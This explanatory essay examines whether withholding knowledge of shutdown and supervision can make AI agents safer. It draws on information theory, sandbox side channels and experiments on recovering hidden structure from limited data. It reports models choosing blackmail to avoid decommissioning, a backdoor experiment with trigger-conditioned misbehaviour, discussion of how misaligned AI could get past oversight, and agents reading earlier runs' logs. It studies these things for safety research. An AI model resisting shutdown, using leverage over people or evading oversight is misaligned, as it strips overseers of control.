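Knowledge of shutdown can affect a model's choices, as the models' written reasoning in the blackmail test shows. Models that chose blackmail often wrote that being decommissioned would stop them from achieving their goal. After the training on advice, one model wrote that the company's leaders had approved the wipe and had a right to change their priorities, so it should "accept legitimate oversight decisions even when they conflict with my preferences".

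The written reasoning may not have produced either choice. But removing a model's concept of being shut down would remove a reason to accept shutdown as well as a reason to resist it.

That could be a good trade for someone who only wants to be able to shut the agent off, since a computer loses power whether or not the program on it understands electricity. The trade looks worse when people need the agent's help to stop it safely.

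Suppose the warehouse technician wants to move the parcel packer to another machine and leaves a message in its log folder: "Finish the parcel you are on, start nothing new, and cancel any jobs you have running elsewhere." A packer that doesn't know anyone runs it can read the message, but has no reason to treat it differently from a note on a box. It can't tell who is entitled to give the order, or work out what else the technician would want it to stop.

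Developers could train the packer to halt whenever it sees a certain command. This would cover the cases they had thought of. But the packer would also halt when a customer's parcel happened to carry the same word, and it would leave its other jobs running because nobody had trained it to cancel them. To handle a new request sensibly, it needs to know roughly what the request is for.

To accept correction, though, a model mainly needs to understand that people run it, that they sometimes make mistakes and that they may need to correct it. It can understand this without knowing how its developer tests for deception. It may also need some idea of what misbehaviour is, but it needs hardly any detail about supervision.

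### The work that depends on this knowledge

The general facts are also the hardest to do without in ordinary work. Much new software uses AI models, so a programming assistant that had never heard of them would struggle to help build or repair it. Terms such as "machine learning" and "neural networks" were among the most common reasons Tice and colleagues' filter removed a document, but an assistant would need to learn from documents containing them to help with AI research. A model without this knowledge would also be little help to a voter or official trying to understand a proposed law on AI.

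Reading about AI misbehaviour helps a model most in safety work. A researcher might ask a model to check whether another AI's report is honest, or to suggest how a training method could go wrong. A model that had never read about an AI deceiving its developers would have to learn the idea from the request. It would also be less able to notice deception in its own work.

Developers may be able to keep this text and still limit imitation. One option, described in Transformer, is to label stories of harmful AI as bad during pretraining, so that the model learns about such behaviour without treating it as an example to follow. Kyle O'Brien, the first author of *Deep Ignorance*, reports a related experiment in which he and his colleagues trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents where AIs misbehave only when a special marker is present. The model learned to misbehave only under that condition.

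There is a better case for withholding details of how developers supervise their models. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that a misaligned AI that had not read about security measures would have to work out for itself how to get past them, and would be more likely to make a mistake that people could catch. Even a filter that missed some documents would make the AI's task harder, whereas the safety argument about shutdown requires complete ignorance.

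There is probably much less of this text to remove. The filter in *Alignment Pretraining* had only nine terms for AI companies and 29 for safety organisations, which suggests that few groups publish such details, although others then discuss and copy them. O'Brien, Westover and two colleagues have pretrained models with and without text about undermining oversight. Filtering greatly reduced what the models knew about it, but they kept their general knowledge of machine learning.

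Safety researchers who want a model's help designing and testing oversight measures would lose the most. Developers could train a second version on the withheld text and give only those researchers access to it. That would cost more, and the model helping to build oversight would be the one with the most detailed knowledge of it.

### What the model reads at work

A filter controls only what a model learns in training. When someone uses the model, it may read a company's policy on AI, a news story about a model that misbehaved, or a prompt that calls it an AI assistant. It can use what it reads, as in the experiments on dangerous biology.

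*Alignment Pretraining* tested a model whose training data had been filtered to remove most discussion of AI. Each question told the model that it was an AI and described a situation with developers, oversight or rival goals, which gave it enough information to choose between the options. The model still made the bad choice in 31% of the questions drawn from articles.

How much this matters depends on why developers removed the text. If they wanted the model to be ignorant of shutdown, one email mentioning it could undo their work. If they wanted to weaken a tendency to imitate fictional villains, one story in a search result would probably strengthen that tendency less than thousands in pretraining would, though none of these experiments tested this. Hiding details of supervision is an intermediate case, because a model with a search tool could look them up, but developers could block the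 relevant pages, and the search would leave a record.

Developers could also cut the model off from email, company documents and the internet. That would bring it much closer to the sealed warehouse, but it would no longer be the assistant most customers want. If a model reads widely at work, developers would be safer assuming it will learn that people can stop it, and preparing it for that.

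## How much about the outside could be inferred in principle?

A model that reads emails and news stories can learn about off switches from what people write. A parcel-packing AI that saw only shelves, boxes and scores would have to infer that off switches exist. How much it could infer would depend partly on its intelligence, but information theory sets limits that apply however intelligent it is.

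### Measuring information in bits

*A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) treats a message as a choice from a set of possible messages. The unit of information is the bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking out one of N equally likely possibilities takes log₂ N bits, so each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities one can tell apart.

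When some outcomes are more likely than others, the average information in learning the outcome is its entropy:

H(X) = Σ p(x) × log₂(1/p(x))

With short logs, someone restarts the packer's computer in 20% of runs. Learning that a restart happened gives 2.3 bits of information, because a restart is fairly surprising, and learning that none happened gives 0.3 bits. The average is 0.72 bits per run.

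Mutual information is the amount that one thing reveals about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty left about X after learning Y. Suppose either Ann or Ben is on duty, with equal probability, and Ann restarts the computer in 30% of runs while Ben restarts it in 10%. The uncertainty about who is on duty is then 1 bit, and seeing whether a single run has a restart removes only 0.047 bits of it on average. Evidence accumulates over many runs. If the same person stays on duty for 50 runs and 15 of them have restarts, the odds are more than 2,000 to 1 that it is Ann.

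Data can have high entropy without containing any information about the outside. If the simulation shuffles its boxes at random, their order might take thousands of bits to describe, but the order has no mutual information with the technicians' shifts.

### What no reasoner can exceed

Let W be the state of the outside world, D all the data an agent receives and A whatever it concludes. Two limits then hold at any level of intelligence:

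I(W;A) ≤ I(W;D) ≤ H(D)

The right-hand limit means that data cannot carry more information about the outside than their own entropy. The left-hand one is the data-processing inequality, which means that thinking about the data cannot add to that information. To prove it, we can split what D and A together reveal about W in two ways:

I(W;D) + I(W;A|D) = I(W;A) + I(W;D|A)

The agent's conclusions A depend on the outside W only through the data D. Someone who already has D therefore learns nothing more about W from A, so the second term is zero. The last term cannot be negative, so I(W;A) cannot be larger than I(W;D).

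If the packer received only one yes-or-no signal per run, ten runs could give it at most 10 bits. It could then tell apart at most 1,024 equally likely outside worlds, even if it were far more intelligent than any human. A less capable agent might learn much less. (How close a real mind could get to the limit is a separate question, although Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* imagines minds that extract a great deal from very little.)

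D has to include everything that shaped the agent, such as its program and its training. If developers train 1,000 packers and keep the one they like best, their choice can add at most 10 bits of information about what they like. The limits are averages, so an agent may occasionally get a clue that reveals much more than usual.

The limits also don't cover what an agent can work out without data. It could prove theorems, or calculate which laws of physics would allow life. It might conclude that intelligent beings often evolve in universes with certain laws, but it would need data to find out whether they had evolved in the universe around it.

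### Why twenty bits can be enough

Singling out one of a million equally likely hypotheses takes about 20 bits of information (log₂ 1,000,000). Twenty reliable yes-or-no answers would be enough if each one ruled out half of the remaining hypotheses. Twenty bits is very little, since three characters of ordinary computer text take up 24.

Most clues are less reliable than this, because a false hypothesis can also fit them by chance. Bayes' rule shows how such a clue d should change the odds on a hypothesis H:

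P(H|d) / P(not H|d) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(d|H) / P(d|not H)]

The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the clue is if H is true than if it is false. A ratio of 2 is one bit of evidence and doubles the odds. If H is one of a million equally likely hypotheses, its odds start at 1 to 999,999, and 20 bits of evidence bring them only to about even. Each false hypothesis has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of fitting evidence that strong, so on average about one of the 999,999 will fit it. With 27 bits, the odds on H rise to 134 to 1.

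Yudkowsky makes the same point with a lottery in *How Much Evidence Does It Take*. There are 131,115,985 possible tickets, and a set of boxes that each beep for the winning ticket and for a quarter of the losing ones, so each beep gives 2 bits of evidence that a ticket is the winner. A losing ticket has less than a one-in-a-million chance of making ten separate boxes beep, but there are so many tickets that on average more than 100 losing ones would do so. A ticket that passes all ten is therefore still very unlikely to be the winner. It takes 14 boxes to raise the odds to about 2 to 1 in the ticket's favor, and 17 to make the chance of being wrong less than 1%.

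An agent in a sandbox could make the same mistake by treating a striking coincidence as proof that someone was watching it. But 27 bits is still a tiny leak, so developers can't assume an agent will stay ignorant just because little information reaches it.

This works only if the agent's prior already includes the right answer. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by a likelihood ratio, so no evidence can raise odds that start at zero. An agent that could consider only closed warehouses would have to explain every restart as a quirk of the warehouse.

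### Worlds that look the same from inside

Suppose one warehouse computer has an off switch that nobody ever touches, and another has no switch but is otherwise identical. Both would send the packer exactly the same data, so the likelihood ratio between the two possibilities is always 1. The packer's odds would therefore stay equal to its prior odds, however intelligent it was.

The data must match for every action the agent could take, since otherwise it could tell the two worlds apart by trying something new.

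The two warehouses differ for a developer, because someone might use the switch tomorrow. The packer can't learn which warehouse it is in, but its prior may still give the switch a substantial probability, and a planner can act on that. A positivist about evidence might say that two theories are one theory in different words if they give every possible observation the same probability. A note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with the less controversial claim that theories are different if they give different probabilities.

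### The universal prior and Pac-Man

In the 1960s, the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior for a reasoner that starts with no knowledge of its world. It treats each possible explanation as a computer program and favours short programs. The weight it gives to a string of data x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p)

The sum runs over every program p whose output begins with x, and the lengths are in bits. An explanation that is 20 bits longer therefore starts out about a million times less likely. AIXI, the ideal learner that Cohen and colleagues contrasted with their boxed agent, uses a prior of this kind. No computer can calculate this prior exactly, and the lengths depend somewhat on the programming language.

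Cannell relied on this prior in the debate that followed *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes*. He claimed that even AIXI could not escape from the video game Pac-Man, because the game contains too little information for it to learn about anything as complicated as people. A simple set of rules explains everything that happens in the maze. Countless longer explanations fit equally well, including one in which apes evolve into humans, who invent computers and Pac-Man and then trap AIXI inside the game. An agent in the maze would have no grounds for preferring that explanation to the others.

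Suppose each explanation with an outside world takes 100 more bits to describe than the rules alone. Each one then starts out 2^100 times less likely than the rules alone, and since they all predict the same maze, no observation can change that ratio. There could be as many as 2^100 of these explanations, so the agent might still think it quite likely that some outside exists. But its belief would be spread over so many possible outsides that it would have almost no idea which one is real.

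Another participant correctly objected that if people were playing the game, AIXI could learn a lot about them from how they played. A player who picks one of four directions every second could send up to 7,200 bits an hour. Cannell's argument therefore works only for a game that runs by itself.

It also assumes that the game's rules are the shortest explanation of what the agent sees. A game is full of arbitrary details, such as the shape of the maze, and each one makes its program longer. Suppose, using invented figures, that the program takes 50,000 bits, while the laws of physics take 5,000 and locating the game in the universe they produce takes another 2,000. The prior would then favour the physics explanation, which includes people. Nobody knows the real figures, and an agent would have to simulate a universe to compare the two explanations. Cannell had not proved his claim, though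 he said he was as sure of it as that 2 + 2 = 4.

The worlds he wanted to build would contain far more information than Pac-Man. In a simulated Earth, anyone who looked through a telescope would see our sky, reconstructed from the best astronomical data. The AIs living there might never suspect they had designers, but much of what they learned about physics and people would also be true outside.

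One reader pointed out that the hero of *The Truman Show*, a film about a man who unknowingly lives on the set of a television show, needed little more than a feeling that something was wrong to start testing his world, and he kept testing it until the deception failed. Cannell replied that a set like that is much easier to see through than a good simulation. He thought we probably live in a simulation ourselves, and that our universe contains too little information for us to discover much about whatever is outside it.

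### A program that cannot observe its machine

Someone outside a computer can learn about a computation by timing it or by measuring the machine's sound or magnetic field. These unintended routes are called side channels. David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who posts as davidad, argued in the forum post *Side-channels* that developers can prevent information from leaking the other way, from the surroundings into the computation.

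One is the strict rule mentioned earlier, that all the training data must be just as likely in a universe with octopus-like AI developers and different physics as in ours. In terms of Bayes' rule, every input must have a likelihood ratio of 1 between the two universes.

The other is that the computer runs the program deterministically, so the same inputs always produce the same result. The program has no clock, network connection or source of random numbers, and the computer's memory corrects its own errors. The program then behaves like a mathematical function such as multiplication. The correct answer to a multiplication is the same on every calculator, so it can't be used to infer what the calculator is made of.

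If both premises hold, nothing inside the program can depend on whether humans or octopuses built it, so the program cannot learn any particular facts about human psychology or biology. At most, it could learn that whoever runs it has a certain amount of computing power, and Dalrymple suspects it couldn't be sure even of that.

The conclusion follows from the premises because the two worlds send the program identical inputs. The program could still be harmful. Dalrymple points out that if people read its output, the effects on them could spread in ways that are hard to notice.

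The warehouse does not meet the premises, because a restart that lowers the score lets in information from outside. Developers could fix this by saving the program's state and resuming each run exactly where it stopped. The packer would then see the same things and earn the same score with or without an interruption, so it could not learn about restarts and would have no incentive to prevent them. Saving the state would protect against both planning and blind selection, whereas ignorance alone protects only against planning. A permanent shutdown would still prevent the packer from finishing its run.

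### Number formats, parallel hardware and memory errors

Readers of Dalrymple's post mostly questioned whether real hardware could meet his conditions. One pointed out that even deterministic code can reveal how a computer works. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the total. On a machine that keeps only three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 does the same. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. The total therefore reveals something about how the machine divided up the work.

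Dalrymple replied that engineers in other universes would probably choose similar number formats. Human manufacturers all moved from decimal to binary machines, which suggests that binary is a natural choice. He would expect at least 10% of alien computers to use even a rather specialised way of storing very small numbers. He agreed that developers should remove details that vary between manufacturers.

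The reader answered that each design choice still adds a few bits of information. A feature that 10% of alien computers share gives 3.3 bits, so ten such independent features would give 33 bits, enough to narrow the possibilities to one design in ten billion. However, this information is about computers, and very little about viruses or human minds could be inferred from it. It would matter more if the worry were that the program might find a weakness in its own sandbox.

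Parallel hardware causes a different problem. Large training runs use many processors at once, and if the program combines their results in the order they arrive, small differences in speed can change the outcome. Dalrymple answered that developers can set the order in advance, although some processors will then have to wait for others. He thought modern methods for very large training runs already avoid most of this variation for other reasons. Programs on blockchains, which are records that many computers maintain together, already run deterministically because all the computers have to agree on the result. He admitted that ordinary sandboxes don't make programs deterministic and that doing so on graphics processors would take extra work.

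Another reader called the argument circular. A program can learn about its surroundings only through something that varies with them, so ruling out all such variation assumes the conclusion. This is a fair description of the logic, but it leaves open the engineering question of whether a physical computer can behave like a mathematical function. The reader was not confident that it could, because processors have undiscovered faults, and one of these might give a program an unintended way to measure time.

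Memory errors are easier to put numbers on. Cosmic rays occasionally flip a bit in a computer's memory, and error correction catches most of these flips but not all. Dalrymple cited a US government study that found between 0.2 and 20 memory faults per billion device-hours in large computing clusters. He estimated that training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took 1 to 3 million device-hours. The expected number of faults in the whole training run is therefore between

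(0.2 / 1,000,000,000) × 1,000,000 = 0.0002

and

(20 / 1,000,000,000) × 3,000,000 = 0.06

Even at the higher figure, about 94% of such runs would have no faults. A run with 100 times as many device-hours would have between 0.02 and 6 faults on average, so the low count is less reassuring for larger models.

Dalrymple's other reply holds for runs of any size. He argued that these errors are almost perfectly random and reflect nothing useful about life on Earth. It might take 40 bits to specify which part of a large memory had failed, but those bits would have almost no mutual information with human biology. A program might take the error as a sign that it was running on a machine, but it could explain the error equally well as a very rare random event in its world.

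### What text written by people gives away

Text written by people violates the premise about inputs, however carefully developers control the hardware. Dalrymple makes this point about the large collections of web pages that developers commonly use for training. An English encyclopaedia would be extraordinarily unlikely to appear in the octopus universe, so its likelihood ratio between the two universes is far from 1.

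English text differs from random characters first in its spelling. Shannon noted that E is more common than Q in English, and TH more common than XP. He put the frequency of E at 12% and that of W at 2%. If the 26 letters and the space were all equally common, each would make up 3.7% of the text. Each E is therefore 1.7 bits of evidence that the text is English, and each W is 0.9 bits of evidence against it. Over a full page, the evidence for English adds up to hundreds of bits.

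Letter frequencies alone would not teach an AI about off switches. An AI learning about the outside from text also needs the text to be connected to the world. Shannon noted that messages often refer to things in the world, but he set this aside because it didn't affect the engineering problem of sending them. People write about restarting computers because people restart computers, so their text has mutual information with computers, restarts and the people responsible.

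A single sentence can be very strong evidence. In *Strong Evidence Is Common*, Mark Xu describes telling someone his name. He puts the odds that a given person is called Mark Xu at about one to a million, but thinks that his listener would afterwards have accepted a bet at 20 to 1 that this was the name on his driving licence. Hearing the name therefore gave the listener about 24 bits of evidence. The listener already knew English and how people use names. An AI would first have to learn these from other text, but ordinary training data contains plenty of examples of both.

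Cannell thought that a simulated AI would be irrational to believe someone who told it that it was in a box. Whether it would be irrational depends on how often people in its world make such claims falsely. If they often do, the AI could reasonably ignore the claim. But the rules of a world as regular as Pac-Man's would not explain a message about computers and their owners, so the AI would have to consider that someone outside might have sent it.

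Filtering the text reduces this information but may leave a lot of it. Suppose that either Ann or Ben restarts the machines this week, and developers want to hide which of them it is. One document says Ann is working days. Another says whoever works days will restart the machines. Together the documents identify Ann, which is one bit of information, but each alone carries zero bits because it makes neither person more likely. A filter that scored each document separately for what it revealed about the answer would let both through.

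## How much hidden structure has actually been recovered from limited data?

The two documents about Ann expose her only to a reader who combines them. Information theory limits what a perfect reasoner could extract from such clues. Real reasoners extract less, and people disagree about how much less. The evidence comes from a well-known story, puzzles people set one another and a growing number of experiments on AI systems.

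### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky set his story *That Alien Message* (2008) on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. Stars begin to flicker, one every second, and spell out a binary message. After a month and a half they stop, having sent 4,194,304 bits. A second message arrives ten years later, and then a third. Physicists work out that the messages are pictures of a five-dimensional world, and by the third they understand much of how things move there. People eventually conclude that their universe is a simulation on the senders' computer, and trick the senders into letting them out.

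Yudkowsky uses his story to argue that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He adds that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still prefer Newton's theory. The story can't count as evidence for this, because Yudkowsky decided what its physicists would find.

In April 2023, a computational physicist who writes as titotal went through the claim frame by frame. One frame rules out every world that doesn't fit it, but still leaves infinitely many. If the apple has turned slightly by the second frame, marks near its middle have moved further than marks near its edge, which suggests a solid object in three dimensions. The third frame gives the first sign of acceleration. If y₁, y₂ and y₃ are the distances fallen, and Δt is the time between frames, then

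y₃ − 2y₂ + y₁ = a × Δt²

In video shot at 30 frames a second, an object falling on Earth drops about 1.1 centimetres farther in each interval between frames than in the one before. Three frames give only one such difference, so they can't show that the acceleration is constant. A fourth frame gives a second difference to compare with the first. After a few dozen frames, titotal points out, each new one adds almost nothing.

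Constant acceleration is also weak evidence for Newton's law that all masses attract each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move about 1.3 nanometres towards the other in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is ten times smaller because of an arithmetic error.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder than the other apple pulls on it. To explain the fall by Newton's law, the AI would have to suppose that something out of view is about 10²⁵ times heavier than the apple. A simpler explanation would be that the ground pulls everything down equally, or that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship.

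Telling Einstein's theory from Newton's is harder still. Near the Earth's surface their predictions differ by roughly one part in a billion. Over a fall of one metre, that is a nanometre, and a single pixel might cover a million times that distance.

Finally, titotal revealed that software containing neither theory had generated the article's pictures of an apple and some grass. An AI that worked out general relativity from them would have been wrong about how they were made.

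Readers had good answers to parts of titotal's argument. titotal had argued that Newton's law takes fewer lines of code to simulate than Einstein's. One reader replied that lines of code measure how easy a law is to compute. The prior behind Yudkowsky's claim favours laws that are short to state, and Einstein's equations are short in the right mathematical language. titotal accepted that general relativity is a natural idea for someone who already knows the physics of light and electricity, as Einstein did, but replied that an AI with three pictures knows neither.

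Another reader observed that a camera frame contains megabytes of data, while the basic laws of physics might fit in a kilobyte. But to explain the frame, the AI would also have to describe a planet, an apple, a camera and how the camera turns light into numbers, and that description could be far longer than the laws.

Yudkowsky claimed only that general relativity would be under consideration, which is a weak claim. A mind that works through every short theory could list it before seeing any frames. The accelerating spaceship helps his case a little, since thinking about an accelerating lift led Einstein to the theory. But titotal is right that the frames give almost no reason to prefer general relativity to its rivals. In the warehouse, a very capable parcel packer might similarly list "something outside restarts my computer" among its hypotheses on the first day. To learn that long logs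 make restarts rarer, it would need data from runs in which it wrote long logs.

### Files from pretend aliens

In June 2022, a contest on LessWrong tested, on a small scale, whether people could recover hidden structure from limited data. Entrants received an unexplained binary file, supposedly from a friend at NASA, and had two weeks to work out the process that generated it. They collaborated and solved it in two days.

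The file contained 2,095 numbers. The first three were 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5, and a short program generated the rest by moving along the list. If the next two numbers, x and y, were both less than 2 in size, the program added three numbers to the end,

xy + 1, x − y, y − x

and moved forward two places. Otherwise it added x/2 and moved forward one place. The early numbers therefore included 0.65, which is half of 1.3, and the pair −1.15 and 1.15.

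One entrant guessed that the file used the 64-bit format that ordinary computers use to store decimals. Others noticed the halves and the matching pairs, and before long someone had written a program of a few hundred characters that reproduced the file exactly. The organiser counted this as evidence for the power of intelligence but thought the puzzle had been too easy, because the number format was familiar and the file recorded everything the original program had done.

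The harder sequel, *Challenge*, used a program of about the same length, built only from whole-number arithmetic, simple logic and lists. Its author expected to be "shocked" if anyone solved it. By May 2024, almost two years later, nobody had posted a solution in its discussion thread. In the first puzzle, each number depended on at most two earlier ones, so entrants could discover the rules one at a time. The sequel seems to have offered no way to do this, and its program took nearly ten minutes to run. Running a million candidate programs of that speed to the end, one after another, would take 19 years.

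Data can therefore have a short explanation, and contain enough information to identify it, without anyone being able to find it. Encryption is the extreme case. A million zeros encrypted with a good password have a very short description, but no known method would recover that description from the encrypted file.

Messages designed to be understood are at the other extreme. *The SETI Decrypt Challenge* describes a mock message from space, nearly two million bits long, that the astronomer René Heller posted on social media. It contained pictures and some mathematics to help readers decode the rest, and within a month 66 people had sent him correct solutions. The contents of a sandbox are unlikely to be as easy to interpret, but developers don't usually encrypt them either.

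### Structure without meaning

In the debate that led to the contest, one sceptic objected that finding structure is different from finding out what it means. He described a million-byte file of readings from a machine's sensors. A clever reader could discover that the file repeats every 20 bytes, and that four bytes in each group change slowly. But those bytes might record a temperature, a pressure, or a raw voltage that can't be interpreted without the manufacturer's conversion table. More readings of the same kind wouldn't necessarily settle the question. People who decode unknown file formats usually change something they understand, such as a date, and see which bytes change.

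The sceptic later made his own test file. He first generated a stream of readings from many imaginary sensors, but decided this was too hard and used a picture instead. He disguised the picture with an unusual number format, error-checking bits and random noise. A reader spotted an image in the raw data, worked out nearly every layer of the disguise and recovered the formula for the noise. A reverse image search then identified the picture as a stock photograph of a bismuth crystal.

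The reader knew what photographs look like and how cameras record colour, so the experiment didn't test the sceptic's objection about sensor readings. That objection applies directly to the warehouse, where the planner with two average scores found a pattern without learning what caused it.

### Facts that nobody stated

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models could work out a fact that never appears in their training data but follows from many separate documents, a problem like the one with Ann. In one experiment, they fine-tuned models on the distances between known cities and a place identified only by a code number. Afterwards, with no distances in the prompt and no written reasoning, a model could state that the place was Paris and use this to answer other questions.

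Models trained only on the results of coin flips could tell whether the coin was biased. Others, trained on pairs of inputs and outputs, could write down the function that connected them. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for more complicated structures. Still, filtering out every mention of a place's name would not have stopped these models from identifying the place.

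Distances to three cities with known locations are enough to fix a point on a globe. The models already had those locations and a lot of information about Paris, so they only had to connect the code number to Paris.

Later work suggests that this can take less inference than it seems to. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that in many such experiments, fine-tuning had roughly the same effect as adding one fixed pattern to the model's internal activity. The pattern pushed the model towards a general concept, whatever the question was. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless personal details, such as a taste for Wagner. No single detail identified anyone, but together they matched Hitler, and the model began to answer as if it were him. This model,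 too, was connecting clues to someone it already knew about.

Models do worse when both of the facts they need to combine are new to them. In *The Two-Hop Curse*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained models on pairs of invented facts in separate documents, much like the documents about Ann. The models learned each fact and could combine them when they reasoned in writing, but without written reasoning they did no better than chance. If a filter let through both documents about Ann, a model might therefore be able to work out her name only if it could reason in writing before answering.

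### Physics without the twentieth century

A more demanding experiment leaves a discovery, and everything people wrote after it, out of the training data. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed training a model only on what people knew in 1911, to see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. This is now called the Einstein test.

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model with 3.3 billion parameters on 22 billion tokens of pre-1900 writing. He described experiments to it that had puzzled physicists at the time, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about the lift. According to 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a report in a Chinese science newspaper, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses. This is close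 to Einstein's 1905 idea that light comes in packets. Mostly, though, the model failed, producing phrases that sounded like the physics of its period but did not follow from the experiments.

Even the near miss is hard to interpret, because some versions of the model were trained on text from after 1900. Hla writes in his notes on *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* that the training data for his standard base model included some later text, and that he trained a cleaner model to replace it. A chat version, *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, was trained further on physics texts from before 1905. Max Planck had proposed in December 1900 that energy comes in fixed amounts, so those texts could have contained a large part of the answer.

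A larger project had the same trouble. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They filtered out documents containing phrases that seemed too modern, but an earlier, smaller version could still name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list laws he had signed. The larger model had learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

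Some documents carried the wrong date, and some old books had modern introductions or footnotes. If one token in 10,000 was too recent, the model would have been trained on 26 million tokens of later writing, the equivalent of a few hundred books. Fine-tuning added more modern influence, because present-day Claude models graded the old-text model's answers and held conversations with it. Smaller projects also struggle to exclude later text. In *Making a vintage LLM from scratch*, Constantin (2026) describes building a hobby model for about $80 and calls limiting the text to a specific year "error prone".

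The 1930 model's most interesting result was in computer programming. Its training text contained nothing about digital computers, but when Levine and colleagues gave it a few example Python programs, it could sometimes write another. Given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. All its correct programs were either one line long or small changes to an example, and it did far worse than a similar model trained on the web. It got this far because it could work from examples, which is much easier than inventing the idea of a program.

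Removing all text written after 1930 also leaves in a lot that a safety filter would need to remove. People had been switching off machines for decades, and *R.U.R.*, Karel Čapek's play about robots that rebel against their makers, had appeared in English by 1923. A model trained on nothing about computers could still have been trained on text about an artificial worker that didn't want to be shut down.

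Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind thinks language models will keep failing at discoveries like Einstein's. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), he argues that Einstein had too little data to find general relativity by generalising from examples, and could not have deduced it because its starting assumptions were new, so he had to invent an explanation first. Zahavy thinks the structure of today's language models prevents them from doing this.

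The old-text experiments fit his view but are weak evidence for it, because the models were small by current standards and much of their training text was full of scanning errors. Levine and colleagues found that a model learned only 30% as efficiently from ordinary machine transcriptions as from human ones. Nobody has tried the test with a model as capable as the best ones of 2026, and there may not be enough old writing to train one.

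An experiment with simulated planets avoids the problem of old text. The economist and computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and his colleagues trained a model on many invented solar systems that obeyed Newton's laws. According to 张, the model learned something, but not the law of gravity. It produced a different, incorrect law for each solar system. So a model can find regularities without finding the rule that causes them.

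### Worlds with other laws

None of these models could run its own experiments, but in June 2026 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) reported tests of AI agents that could. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes five simulated worlds that ARIA staff built, covering chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Each world had about five hidden rules that differed from those on Earth, so the agents could not find them by recalling a textbook. The agents had three to six instruments and up to 24 hours. One agent proposed hypotheses, another chose which to test, and a third ran the experiment.

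The results varied greatly between worlds. Agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world and all but one in the causal world. Agents using Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found every causal rule but only two in chemistry. In the other three worlds, neither model found more than three of the five rules, and there were some that no model found. These scores slightly overstate performance, because ARIA counted the best of three runs and didn't penalize false rules. However, scores had risen sharply over the previous six months, and both companies have since released stronger models.

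The agents did much better than the old-text models, probably partly because they could experiment. They could change one thing at a time, which titotal thought anyone discovering physical laws would have to do. But they also started with far more knowledge. They had read about modern science, so they knew what kinds of rules a world might have and how to design a controlled experiment. Everything in ARIA's worlds was also observable, whereas the AI can't observe the technician in another room.

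Some agents also used a source of information that nobody had planned for. When logs from earlier attempts were visible, these agents tried to read them instead of rediscovering the rules, so ARIA had to isolate the runs from one another. Old logs are useful evidence to an agent. For example, a parcel packer that can read them might find several that stop mid-sentence.

### A clock from the 1990s

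One striking recovery in 2026 started from a handful of long numbers, the "seeds" used in a US standard for elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much of the world's internet traffic. The National Security Agency had supplied the seeds without explanation, and some people suspected it had chosen them to create a secret weakness. One of its employees reportedly remembered making them from a joke phrase, so people spent years trying possible phrases.

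In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* that an internal Claude model had found the source of the curves' seeds in less than half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock, which makes a deliberate weakness in the curves much less plausible. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a reward for the answer, reproduced the result.

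Each seed is 160 bits long, so nobody could find its source by trying every possibility. But if the generator's clock counted seconds and someone started it at an unknown moment within a ten-year period, there would be only about 315 million possible starting points (28 bits), and a computer could try them all quickly. The chance that any of the wrong ones would reproduce even a single seed is about 1 in 2¹³², so a match is practically certain to be right. The people trying phrases had the same seeds and plenty of computing power, but they were searching the wrong set of explanations.

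### What the solvers already knew

The cases line up fairly well by how much of the answer the solver had before it started.

| Hidden structure | What the solver already had | What it recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the seeds | Knowledge of common generators, and an exact way to check | The source, in under half an hour |
| Unnamed city | Detailed knowledge of the city | Its name, though not reliably |
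| Disguised photograph | Knowledge of images and file formats | The picture and most of the disguise |
| First contest file | The number format and simple arithmetic | The whole program, in two days |
| Sequel file | The programming language and some hints | Nothing posted by May 2024 |
| ARIA's worlds | Scientific method, but not the rules | From two rules to all of them, with the two best models |
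| Gravity from orbits | Many example orbits | Wrong laws |
| Physics after 1900 | Physics up to about 1900 | A few suggestive phrases |

Solvers did best when the answer was something they already knew, or a simple combination of such things, and when they could check a guess exactly. A few bits of evidence can then pick out the right candidate. Solvers did much worse when they had to invent the kind of explanation as well as choose the right one. The sequel file shows that familiar ingredients aren't always enough, because there may be too many ways to combine them and no sign of whether guesses are getting closer.

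This pattern spans very different tasks, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment that varied only the solver's knowledge. The weakest results also came from some of the smallest models, and people are more likely to publicise solved puzzles. Talented humans have invented new kinds of explanation from sparse data, and future AI systems may do so more often.

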